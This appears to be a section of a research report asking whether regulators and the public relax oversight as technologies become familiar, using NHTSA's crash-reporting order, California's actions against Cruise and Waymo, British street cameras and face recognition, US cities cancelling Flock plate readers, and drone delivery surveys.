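In the United States, the federal agency NHTSA looks for defects in vehicles and can order recalls, while states decide whether and where driverless cars may drive. Since 2023, NHTSA has reduced the crash reporting it requires, and California has twice ordered a company's driverless cars off some or all of its roads. If regulators relax along with the public, NHTSA would have reduced reporting as people grew more comfortable with the cars, and California would have become slower to act.

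### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 in June 2021. It covers Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A company must report certain crashes if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so that NHTSA can decide which ones to investigate.

The order defines a crash broadly enough to include a collision between two other vehicles that never touch the automated car, if the car contributed to it or someone alleges that it did. That would include the October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, which Waymo's own safety comparison leaves out.

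At first, companies had 24 hours to report a crash if it caused serious injury or death, required a car to be towed, or inflated an airbag, according to FleetOwner. NHTSA has since amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, came with an online portal for filing reports. The other two, from April 2023 and April 2025, changed what companies had to send. The table compares the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) with the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

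| | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | Report within 5 days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist is involved | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | Report within 5 days, but only if a vehicle hits them |
| An airbag inflates | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days for Levels 3 to 5, no report for Level 2 |
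| Lesser crash, Levels 3 to 5 | Report the next month | Report the next month, except for some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less |
| A month with nothing to report | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Several companies share responsibility for a vehicle | Each must report | One report is usually enough |

The $1,000 exception is narrow because it lets a company skip the report only if another vehicle was involved and the company's own car did not hit anything. Typically, someone has bumped into a robotaxi. For example, if a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian who steps into the road, the car behind might hit its bumper and cause $500 of damage. The 2023 version required the company to report this within a day because the pedestrian had contributed to the crash, but since June 2025 the company has not had to report it at all.

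### What the cuts saved

In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year on these reports, down 39% from 31,319. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because part of it comes from NHTSA's expectation that experienced companies will do the paperwork faster. Abolishing some kinds of report saved 5,639 hours, and lighter duties account for the remaining savings.

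At the agency's estimated labour cost of about $126 an hour, the whole reduction saves roughly $1.5 million a year, or $14,000 for each of the 110 or so companies involved. That is a weak reason to give up useful information. A better reason is to reduce the workload of NHTSA's own staff, who have to read the crash reports, because the agency still expects more than 9,000 new ones a year, about 25 a day.

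NHTSA's main argument is that, after reviewing thousands of reports, it believes "fender bender" incidents are less likely to produce information it can act on. This is the learning view applied to a regulator. It is a reasonable argument, but NHTSA did not say in the notice how many of its investigations had begun with minor crashes.

The exception also removes reports that could reveal a tendency to stop in the wrong place or for too long, the usual software fault in the Waymo crashes discussed earlier. Cars with this fault tend to get hit from behind, and the first few collisions may do little damage. NHTSA accepts that automated cars can contribute to crashes while stationary, but says companies must still report the serious ones. It relies on complaints and news stories to find the rest.

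The 2023 version stated that the search for defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". The 2025 version omits this passage, although the underlying law is the same.

The "fender bender" argument does not explain the biggest cut, which was to Level 2 reports, because a car that needs towing has more than minor damage. NHTSA says Levels 3 to 5 deserve closer oversight because no human is driving. That is a reason to treat the two groups differently, but it applied equally in 2023, when the agency wanted reports of towed cars from both.

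Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticized this cut, but its larger complaint was that NHTSA had done nothing about companies that fail to report crashes they should. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains one way this happens. A company has to report a crash only once it has received notice of it, and some carmakers do not set up their cars to send crash data. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called.

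Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to make companies look for crashes whenever they have the technical means. This objection is stronger than the one about minor crashes because it concerns deaths that NHTSA can miss for weeks. But the gap existed before 2025, so it can't be a sign that NHTSA had relaxed.

### Fourteen comments

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for public comments on keeping the order for another three years. It received fourteen, four of them from one person. The eleven commenters included the transport departments of Virginia and Texas, an association of state vehicle regulators, IIHS, Consumer Reports and the carmakers' trade association. Only two were individuals writing in their own names, and neither Waymo nor Tesla commented separately.

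Most Americans wanted driverless cars to be more regulated, but few were evidently following the subject. Fourteen comments aren't enough to show that attention had faded without a comparable count from 2021 or 2023, and a notice about paperwork was always unlikely to draw many. On the alarm view, eleven commenters might even be enough, because several were expert organizations that follow the subject for everyone else.

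Most commenters supported keeping the order but wanted changes, and NHTSA made none. It declined to collect reports of near misses because this would add to companies' work. It also declined to collect the total miles each fleet drives, on the grounds that the order exists to find defects, not to compare companies.

The renewal is better evidence that the matter had become less urgent. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office must approve any such collection of information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks valid approval. NHTSA (2021) asked for emergency approval on 29 June 2021 and got it the next day. On 6 March 2023 it obtained approval for three years, but it did not publish its request for comments on an extension until 4 March 2026, two days before the approval was due to expire. By May it was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" collection,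 which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Companies may well have kept reporting, but NHTSA's power to punish one that stopped was probably in doubt for a while. Overwork is as plausible an explanation for the delay as complacency.

### Plans for permanent rules

The 2025 version of the order will end in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it, unless the agency renews or replaces it, so in effect it has a sunset clause.

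NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent rule, which might be stricter. While the 2023 version was in force, the agency said its proposal could require companies to report more kinds of incidents and disclose their fleet sizes and mileage, according to the law firm Honigman's alert *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The agency expected to publish the proposal that November, but in May 2026 it was still planning one and had just refused to add mileage reporting to the existing order.

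NHTSA is relaxing some requirements for driverless cars while planning new ones. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars that no human will ever drive, and it wants to do the same for mirrors. This doesn't necessarily mean less vigilance, since nobody would use the equipment. In July the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to stop their cars interfering with emergency crews. He also announced plans for the first federal tests of how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials aim to finish those rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but they haven't yet decided what the tests will measure.

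Congress could make it harder for a later administration to drop crash reporting, which NHTSA now requires under an order it can change without asking Congress. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62–2 for a transport bill that would write the present reporting duties into a federal framework for driverless trucks and buses, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The bill would also require manufacturers to show, in a documented "safety case", that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. It calls for a study of whether NHTSA's reporting requirements are adequate.

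The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill for driverless vehicles more generally, advanced by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Peters and her co-authors found that its committee had still not reached a bipartisan agreement by June. The bill would limit what state and local governments can regulate, which matters because a state has taken the toughest action so far.

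### California's two interventions

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need to use the state's roads. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to the DMV, Cruise met its officials the next day but showed them video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA under the federal order, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

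This case supports the alarm view, with a qualification. The crash was impossible to miss, but the company held the most damning evidence, and the DMV learned of it because a second agency was also asking questions. Reporting duties are of limited use if nobody checks what companies send.

California's second intervention concerned Waymo. On 18 May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company suspended its freeway service and recalled thousands of vehicles, and the state imposed its own restrictions. Waymo later returned to the freeways. In November three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A driver's video of the Interstate 280 incident spread widely online.

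The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways effective 11 November, within days of the new incidents. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. The ban covers both passenger rides and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused its freeway rides everywhere else. Carscoops reported in November that the company had issued two more recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

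The two cases give no sign that California grew slower to act or more tolerant, although support for driverless cars among San Francisco's voters rose sharply between them. In 2023 the state acted against an unpopular company after a severe injury and what it considered a misleading account from the company. In 2026 it acted against Waymo, a popular company, even though Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and nothing collided, as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

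The DMV did take almost six months, from 18 May to 11 November, to move from lighter restrictions to a ban. But it gave the repetition as its reason for losing patience. This is the opposite of the drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

The freeway incidents also bear on NHTSA's decision not to collect reports of near misses, which it published on 26 May, eight days after the first incursions. If the cars hit nothing, as Waymo said of the construction site, the order did not require a report. The incursions still led to a recall, because companies must tell NHTSA about safety defects however they are discovered. But these failures happened in full view of road crews and police, and one was caught on camera. NHTSA is much less likely to learn that way of a robotaxi narrowly missing a cyclist on an empty street at night.

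Local pressure has not disappeared either. Traffic jams on 4 July 2026 and the failures during power cuts brought new scrutiny in San Francisco, and the city took its complaints to the federal government, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). City officials were still complaining about robotaxis after residents had lived with them for years.

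### Why did NHTSA ask for less?

Public familiarity does not explain the federal cuts well. NHTSA reduced its demands on robotaxis while American drivers' trust in Levels 4 and 5 was falling. The timing fits better for Level 2, where drivers' trust had risen and NHTSA made its largest cut, but NHTSA did not cite public opinion as a reason. People also still wanted reports. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles.

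A change of government explains the timing much better. According to Consumer Reports, Reuters reported in late 2024 that one of Donald Trump's transition teams had recommended abolishing the reporting programme. NHTSA signed the reduced order on 24 April 2025, about three months after he took office. But politics can't be the whole explanation. The new administration kept the programme despite that recommendation, and the first loosening came in 2023 under President Biden, when NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting crashes involving towed cars or inflated airbags from one day to five.

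Industry pressure is plausible but hard to demonstrate. The 2025 order bears the name of NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser. The list of companies attached to the 2023 version names him as general counsel of Motional, a driverless car developer that had to file reports. Such moves between industry and government are common, and those who have had to comply with a rule may know best which parts are useless. His background does not show that companies got what they wanted. In 2026 NHTSA refused the carmakers' association's request for five business days, instead of five calendar days, to report serious crashes. It also rejected a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems entirely.

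The remaining explanation is evidence, the reason NHTSA itself gives. It is convincing for monthly reports of no crashes and for duplicate reports of the same crash, from which the agency learned little. It is less convincing for minor collisions, and weakest for crashes in which a Level 2 car was towed. Most likely, the change of government determined when NHTSA cut the order, and the agency's experience helped determine which parts it cut. Low public attention may have made the cuts politically easier, but nothing in the record shows that it caused them.

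### What would settle it

Comparing states would help, because they share a federal government but differ in how long their residents have lived with robotaxis. The freeway incidents almost provided a natural experiment. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If it had continued them, researchers could have seen whether Arizona, Florida and Texas followed California's lead. Waymo paused them voluntarily, so those states did not have to decide.

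A broader study could record how many days each state takes to act after a fault becomes public, and whether that interval changes as robotaxis become familiar. The erosion view predicts that states will become slower even where the cars are no safer than before. The learning view predicts that they will become slower only where the safety record has improved. The alarm view predicts that they will stay quick to respond to conspicuous failures, however familiar the cars are. Researchers would have to compare states with similar politics, since the party in power may influence both how early a state admits robotaxis and how strictly it regulates them.

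Such a study could start early with driverless trucks. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that several states are writing rules for them amid public wariness and lawsuits. Researchers could record what each state requires now, while the trucks are new, and check again every year.

Evidence from other countries could help separate the effects of familiarity from those of politics. British regulators, for example, have had little chance to get used to robotaxis. If they cut their reporting rules a few years after a launch, with the same party still in power and no improvement in the crash record, familiarity would be a much likelier explanation than it is in the United States.

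## Do people who accept cameras also accept the new uses made of them?

Street cameras are a better test than driverless cars of what happens when a familiar system gains a new purpose. Britain has had many of them since the 1990s, and police now use them in ways few people had in mind when councils put them up.

*Behind the Camera* (Baillie, 2019), a master's dissertation about a council control room in northern England, collects the best-known counts of British towns and cities with public camera systems. Only two had them in 1987. The number reached 39 by 1993, then doubled about every 23 months to reach 167 by 1997. By the mid-2000s Britain had more than 500 schemes.

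Baillie says the government spent £200 million on public cameras between 1994 and 1999. Goold and colleagues give a figure of £45 million for 1996 to 1999, but this came from a single crime-prevention budget. Nobody has a reliable count of the cameras. The Information Commissioner's Office's *Public Attitudes to the Deployment of Surveillance Techniques in Public Places* (2004) cites an estimate of 2.5 million, while Baillie cites 4.2 million for the mid-2000s and up to 6 million for 2013.

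After the 2008 financial crisis, some councils closed their control rooms because they could no longer afford them. In a 2012 survey of 58 control rooms, a third reported budget cuts of up to 30% in a year. Press criticism of the cameras in those years focused on their cost. The control room Baillie studied kept growing, from 69 cameras in two towns to 128 in five.

### What people thought before and after installation

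Gill and Spriggs (2005) evaluated 13 camera projects for the Home Office in *Assessing the Impact of CCTV*. They compared crime before and after installation with crime in areas without the new cameras, and they surveyed the public. A companion report, *Public Attitudes Towards CCTV* (Spriggs, Argomaniz and colleagues, 2005), presents surveys from 12 of the areas before the cameras arrived, a baseline that most research on familiarity lacks.

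Support for the cameras fell after installation. Gill also said they had mostly failed to reduce crime or make people feel safer, according to IFSEC Global's *CCTV criticism should teach us lessons BSIA* (2005). The researchers could attribute a fall in crime to cameras in only one of the 14 systems in the study, which targeted vehicle crime in car parks.

This result counts against the theory that exposure to surveillance makes people approve of it. Support most likely fell because people learned from experience that the benefits were smaller than they had hoped. But lower support doesn't necessarily mean greater vigilance, since someone who has decided that a camera is useless may pay it even less attention than before.

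The earlier enthusiasm may also have been weaker than it looked. *Public Perceptions of CCTV in Residential Areas* (Gill et al., 2007) cites several studies suggesting that surveys exaggerated support for cameras, including Jason Ditton's work on opinion in Glasgow.

People seem to return to their usual behaviour soon after cameras are installed. In *Social Behavior in Public Space*, Mazerolle, Hurley and Chamlin (2002) observed three sites in Cincinnati and found that new cameras had some deterrent effect for a month or perhaps two, mainly in busy places. They suggested putting up signs and moving the cameras often to keep the novelty from wearing off.

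People may have forgotten about the cameras, or they may have noticed that being filmed had no consequences. A man who drinks in front of a camera for six weeks without hearing from the police has good reason to think they won't act on its footage. The study can't show which explanation is right, but the effect faded much faster than people adjusted their sense of what weather is unusual, which took years.

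### Which new uses people accepted

The Information Commissioner's researchers came closest to asking whether acceptance of cameras extends to new uses. They held ten discussion groups in England in early 2004. Eight met twice, a week apart, and between meetings the participants read stories about how operators might misuse surveillance.

Everyone in the groups knew about street cameras, and most took them for granted. They thought the cameras protected them from violent attack. One man still supported them after police had held him for nearly 13 hours because he looked like an armed robber on film. But the groups reacted very differently to other kinds of surveillance, some of which operators could add to existing cameras.

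| Technology | Typical reaction in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Infrared, for filming in the dark | Entirely acceptable |
| Face recognition | Unsurprising, though a few people worried about mistakes |
| Speed cameras | Legitimate, with complaints about fines and hidden locations |
| Microphones on street cameras | Many strongly rejected them |
| Satellite tracking of cars for road pricing | People liked it less the more they thought about it |
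| Scanners that see through clothing | Shock, though some would accept them at airports |

Whether people accepted a new use depended on its purpose. They already thought cameras were there to catch criminals, and face recognition seemed to help with that. Satellite tracking offered them no protection and let someone see where they had been. The groups were small and chosen partly because their members read newspapers, so the results don't establish how common each view was, but they suggest that a person can welcome a camera and still object to adding a microphone to it.

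### How a camera gains new uses

Function creep usually happens in small steps. Early camera systems recorded onto videotapes that staff had to change and store. The pictures were often so grainy that nobody could identify the people in them. Digital recording improved the pictures and made it practical for software to analyse them.

The next step was software that turns the picture of a number plate into text, which a computer can check against a list or store with the time and place. A camera that once showed traffic can then help reconstruct where a particular car has been. By 2004 British authorities were using plate readers to catch speeding drivers, enforce bus lanes and collect London's congestion charge.

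Public debate over these cameras was mostly about fines. The people in the 2004 groups knew little about automatic plate reading, and found it interesting rather than surprising when the researchers explained it. One man in south London had worked out for himself that the same camera scanned the high street most of the time and monitored the bus lane when the restrictions applied. It had caught him making a U-turn.

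Face recognition followed a similar path. According to Baillie, it was first used in Britain in 1998, in the London borough of Newham. Police now use it in two main ways. In a retrospective search, officers compare a picture from a street camera, a phone or social media with photographs of people they have previously held in custody. Live face recognition checks passers-by against a watchlist.

Retrospective search is the clearer case of function creep because it requires no change to any camera. Once police have the software, they can try to identify faces in any recording they can obtain. All forces in England and Wales can run these searches, and together they run more than 25,000 a month, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use* (2025).

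Yet live face recognition has caused much more public argument than retrospective search, although far fewer forces use it. At least 13 have tried it, according to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Live systems involve vans, signs and officers who stop people in the street, so the public can see them and object. A retrospective search happens on a computer in a police building. In Britain, debate has followed how visible a new use is more closely than how widely it is used.

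William Webster, the official who oversees police biometrics and public cameras, expects face recognition to spread into existing camera networks, officers' body cameras and drones. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also expects video analysis, in which software analyses what people are doing, to radically change what ordinary surveillance cameras can do.

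After a controversy in 1980, Denmark passed a law in 1982 that restricted private organizations' filming of streets and squares. Cameras were still rare, so legislators could set limits before councils, police and shops came to depend on them. Britain didn't start installing cameras on a large scale until about a decade later.

### How much support does face recognition have?

British surveys have found majority support for police face recognition for years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) surveyed 4,109 adults and found that around 70% supported its use in criminal investigations. They also wanted safeguards and government restrictions. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) found that 64% of 3,920 people in England and Wales supported police use and 11% opposed it. The surveys asked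 different questions, so the lower figure in 2025 doesn't show that support fell.

When the Home Office survey asked whether particular uses were at least sometimes acceptable, agreement was far higher than 64%:

| Use | At least sometimes acceptable |
|---|---|
| Searching recorded images for a suspect | 97% |
| Scanning passers-by to find a vulnerable person | 91% |
| Scanning passers-by to find a suspect | 88% |
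| An officer checking someone's identity with a phone | 84% |

It is easy to agree that live scanning is acceptable "at least sometimes". The 88% includes anyone who would allow it only at airports during a terrorist alert, as well as anyone who wants it on every high street. In the survey, acceptance was lower for residential streets than for airports, and higher for serious crimes than for minor ones.

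Support also varied with trust in the police, from 81% among people who trusted them completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. If losing trust lowers support, a police scandal unrelated to cameras could reduce support for face recognition. Only 23% of all respondents said the technology made them feel safer, although personal safety was the main reason people gave for accepting street cameras in 2004.

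### British rules arrive after the technology

In 2020 the Court of Appeal found fault with South Wales Police's use of live face recognition because the force's policy did not set clear limits on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. London's Metropolitan Police later adopted a more detailed policy, revised in September 2024. Its officers may now use live face recognition only at crime hotspots and places linked to missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear.

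The second case began in February 2024, when the software wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the revised policy.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their case against the police over live face recognition in April 2026, according to the High Court of Justice's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges found the policy lawful because it restricted officers' discretion enough. Thompson and Carlo had not argued that the technology was unlawful in principle, and the judges said they were not judging its merits as a policing tool. The courts have made police write clearer rules,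 but they have not decided whether the public wants the technology.

Police and government have kept finding new uses for face recognition. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions, the Home Office reported. The other 79 were presumably complying, so police were using the cameras to supervise people as well as to find wanted ones. In October, Home Office documents described using live face recognition to enforce immigration rules, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Big Brother Watch objected, and the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in official records could lead officers to the wrong people.

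Oversight is getting stricter at the same time. The government proposed a new legal framework in December 2025 and asked for the public's views. In its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises a new statute. The planned independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force that broke the rules from using the technology.

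The new rules are meant partly to let police use face recognition more. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office thinks the existing rules don't give police the confidence to use it at "significantly greater scale". To understand the existing rules, an ordinary person would also have to read four pieces of legislation, national guidance and documents from individual forces. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of live face recognition vans.

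By mid-November 2026 the bill had not reached Parliament, and Webster was still asking whether the watchdog would have enough money. Even if the bill passes quickly, it will come almost three decades after the first use in Newham. The technology has spread faster than the law has changed during that time, although British regulators have not relaxed.

### American cities turn against number-plate cameras

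In the United States, many local governments have recently got rid of cameras they had accepted. Most of the cameras belong to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company. They photograph the backs of passing cars, and police can search the records for a particular vehicle. Michigan Public (2026) reported in February that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies had contracts with the company. Flock says its cameras helped close about a million investigations and find about 10,000 missing people in a year.

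The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, lists 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them expire between the start of 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, appear twice, so the true figure is slightly lower. San Diego has since voted to end its contract, and Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) reports that Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December.

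Cancellations have become more frequent. The Institute lists at least 21 in 2025, the earliest in June, and 30 in the first 22 days of October 2026. It only began publishing its database in August 2026, so it may have missed some older cases. But it lists at least 33 cancellations before March 2026, which is consistent with Fortune's (2026) count of more than 30 cities at the start of that month, so most of the later surge is probably real.

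Attention to plate readers has therefore lasted much longer than attention to an air crash, which mostly disappears within days. Each council vote gives local reporters a new story and campaigners in the next town an example. Richmond, Virginia, explained its decision by saying the cameras were "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them.

The cancellations are still few compared with Flock's customer base. The company says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so roughly one in 20 has left. A spokesperson told TechSpot (2026) that new city partnerships were outnumbering nonrenewals by about ten to one. That ratio may understate departures, because most of the cancellations on the Institute's list ended a contract early and might not count as nonrenewals. Even so, new towns could be adopting the cameras faster than existing customers are removing them.

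### What set off the cancellations

Residents' objections are the most common reason on the Institute's list, and many entries also name a particular cause.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Access by immigration officers | An audit in Woodburn, Oregon, found that federal immigration officers had gained access |
| Misuse by police | An audit in Chandler, Arizona, revealed misuse |
| Searches by outside agencies | Police across the country had searched the data of Bridgewater, Virginia, millions of times |
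| A wrongful arrest | Someone sued over a false arrest linked to the cameras in Cumberland, Rhode Island |
| A state decision | Florida withdrew permission for cameras beside state roads |
| Cost | Itasca County, Minnesota, called the cameras "easy money to cut" |

Several of these are cases of function creep. Towns generally bought the cameras to solve local crimes. As the Trump administration stepped up immigration enforcement, residents began to fear that the same records would be searched to help deport their neighbours, Michigan Public reports.

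Attention can return before anything has gone wrong locally. In February 2026 a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, drew criticism to a planned link between Ring and Flock. The companies dropped the plan, saying it would take too much time and money. Some local governments, such as Sterling, Illinois, acted because of misuse elsewhere. A *Washington Post* investigation, which Fortune (2026) summarized in August, had found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers.

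How long a place had had its cameras seems to have mattered less than the news. Four places decided to cancel theirs between May and September 2026: Grafton, Massachusetts, after one month; Stoughton, Wisconsin, after three months; Robinson, Texas, after about a year; and El Cerrito, California, after three years. If familiarity strongly protected cameras, we would expect the older systems to have survived the outcry. However, a proper test would compare these places with towns that kept their cameras, and even three years is short compared with Britain's decades of living with them.

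The cancellations fit the alarm view best, but the alarms depended on somebody checking, since audits and reporters' requests for records uncovered much of the misuse. It is also unclear how much of the response was renewed vigilance, because people who discover a system for the first time aren't recovering vigilance they had lost. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes a council member, Sarah Parady, who called the cameras mass surveillance imposed "with no public process". An official in Eastpointe, Michigan, was "horrified" by what he learned when he looked into them.

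The outcry has also changed the system for places that kept it. Flock cut the time it normally stores data from 30 days to seven, and officers must now enter a case code before they search. Barnstable, Massachusetts, still cancelled because the new safeguards "fell short". Asheville, North Carolina, ended its contract too, but other local governments still had Flock cameras inside the city.

Councils respond differently. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, ended its contract after learning of unauthorized access to its data, while Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras. Texas and Florida restricted the cameras within two weeks of each other, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026).

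### Does council approval work?

These cities could act quickly because they were customers and could stop paying for the cameras. Someone has to decide whether to renew a contract when it ends, so the end date works like a sunset clause. EFF argues that control over purchasing may be the most direct way to stop mass surveillance. Some cities have also passed ordinances that require the council to approve surveillance technology and receive yearly reports on it.

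San Diego has had such an ordinance since 2022, but the council approved plate readers under it the following year. On 21 October 2026, a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract, as McWhinney (2026) reported in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*. Less than four weeks later, the full council voted unanimously to cancel it. Several members had changed their position around the time the city discovered that an officer might have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract, turn off ALPR* (2026).

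The ordinance gave the council a formal role, but the alleged misuse emerged while members were changing their positions. A yearly report that only counts cameras, searches and arrests is unlikely to reveal such a case. Someone would have to sample the searches and ask the officers to justify them.

Voters can also loosen these rules, as they did in San Francisco. In 2019 it became the first large American city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. The same ordinance required agencies to get approval from the city's elected supervisors for other surveillance tools. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets police use a new tool for up to a year before asking for approval.

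That change followed a public campaign in which crime was a leading issue, and a majority chose to give police more freedom, so it was not a result of fading vigilance. But the new timing could weaken later decisions. After a year of use, supervisors have better evidence about whether a tool works, but they are also judging something officers already rely on. El Paso, Texas, has moved in the opposite direction. When its council shut down 150 plate readers in September 2026, it also barred officials from installing cameras without its approval.

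### Consent to an earlier version

People in the 2004 discussion groups widely agreed that operators should not collect personal information for one purpose and then use it for another. Their acceptance of cameras followed that principle, and American residents applied it too when they objected to immigration officers searching their towns' records.

A lack of protest after a new use begins is poor evidence that people have agreed to it. In the Home Office's 2025 survey, only 422 of the 3,920 respondents had seen or heard of their local police using face recognition, although every force in England and Wales could already search recorded images with it. Most of the others could not have objected to their force's use of it because they did not know about it.

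Nobody in the 2004 groups could remember anyone consulting the public before putting up cameras. One young woman thought cameras were minor compared with what might come later, and expected nobody would ask her about that either. The government eventually held a consultation on face recognition, but by then police had been scanning faces in the street for years.

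## Does acceptance of drones spread from one use to another?

Drones affect the people below them differently depending on their use. A delivery drone brings a household something it ordered, and the neighbours hear it pass. Police use drones to watch people who did not ask for one, often because somebody else called for help. Armed forces use drones to kill people in other countries, who have no vote in the country that sent the drones. If acceptance spread easily from one use to another, a town that had got used to drone deliveries would also object less to police and military drones.

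### A town that lived with delivery drones

In October 2019 Alphabet's Wing began delivering goods by drone to homes in Christiansburg, Virginia, a town of about 22,000 people. In November 2020 researchers at Virginia Tech posted a survey to every home in the town twice and advertised it on Facebook. Of the 821 people whose answers they analysed, 87% felt positive about drone delivery. The positive share had never exceeded 51% in surveys elsewhere (Nelsen, Guthrie and Vinsel, "When the Drone Is in Your Backyard", *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2021).

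Living with the drones probably doesn't explain the whole 36-point gap. Nobody had surveyed the town before deliveries began, and people who liked the service had more reason to reply. Wing paid for the mailing, promotion and incentives, but had no other part in the survey. The pandemic had also made delivery without a courier unusually attractive. Nelsen and colleagues recommend that future studies survey people before and after the drones arrive.

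Noise was the most common complaint about drones in Christiansburg, though only 17% mentioned it, and people who had seen or heard a drone were more likely to do so. In a national survey in 2019, by contrast, 71% of respondents were concerned about privacy and 68% about safety. The results differ partly because Christiansburg's residents had to think of drawbacks themselves, whereas most other surveys gave people a list of risks.

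But a European survey that also let people answer in their own words found the same contrast. *Harmonized Skies* (Stolz, Papenfuß and colleagues, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center, reports that people used the word "privacy" most often to describe their worries about drones. When asked to rate ten concerns, they rated noise lowest. Most had seen or heard a drone, but presumably few lived on a street where drones made deliveries.

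Experience therefore seems to have given people in Christiansburg a new complaint, noise, while older ones faded. This is what we should expect on the learning view, since residents can hear how loud a drone is. They can't tell what its camera records, so their silence about privacy is poor evidence that the risk is small. Three-quarters of those who mentioned noise still felt positive about delivery, compared with about 89% of everyone else.

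Their approval also seems to have been specific to delivery. About half (49%) liked the idea of delivery drones more than drones for other purposes, whereas people elsewhere tend to rank delivery below uses such as emergency management. The Europeans in the German survey gave public and civil uses an average approval of 5.62 out of 7, and private and commercial uses, including parcel delivery, 4.53. If familiarity made people like all drones more, delivery would not obviously have risen in the ranking. But the Christiansburg results don't show whether residents had also become somewhat more tolerant of other drones.

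### How much opinion can move in a few minutes

The German Aerospace Center first surveyed opinion on drones by telephone in 2018. In April and May 2022, it surveyed 2,998 people online about many of the same subjects, and it published the results in 2024. The second survey covered six countries and offered different answer options, so comparing the two would be a poor way to measure whether people had become more accepting.

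In a small experiment within the later survey, Stolz and colleagues tested how stable such opinions are by asking people for their general attitude to drones at the start of the questions on drones and again at the end. The average rose from 4.99 to 5.11 out of 7. In Britain it rose from 4.67 to 5.03, about a third of a standard deviation, while in Poland and Spain it barely changed.

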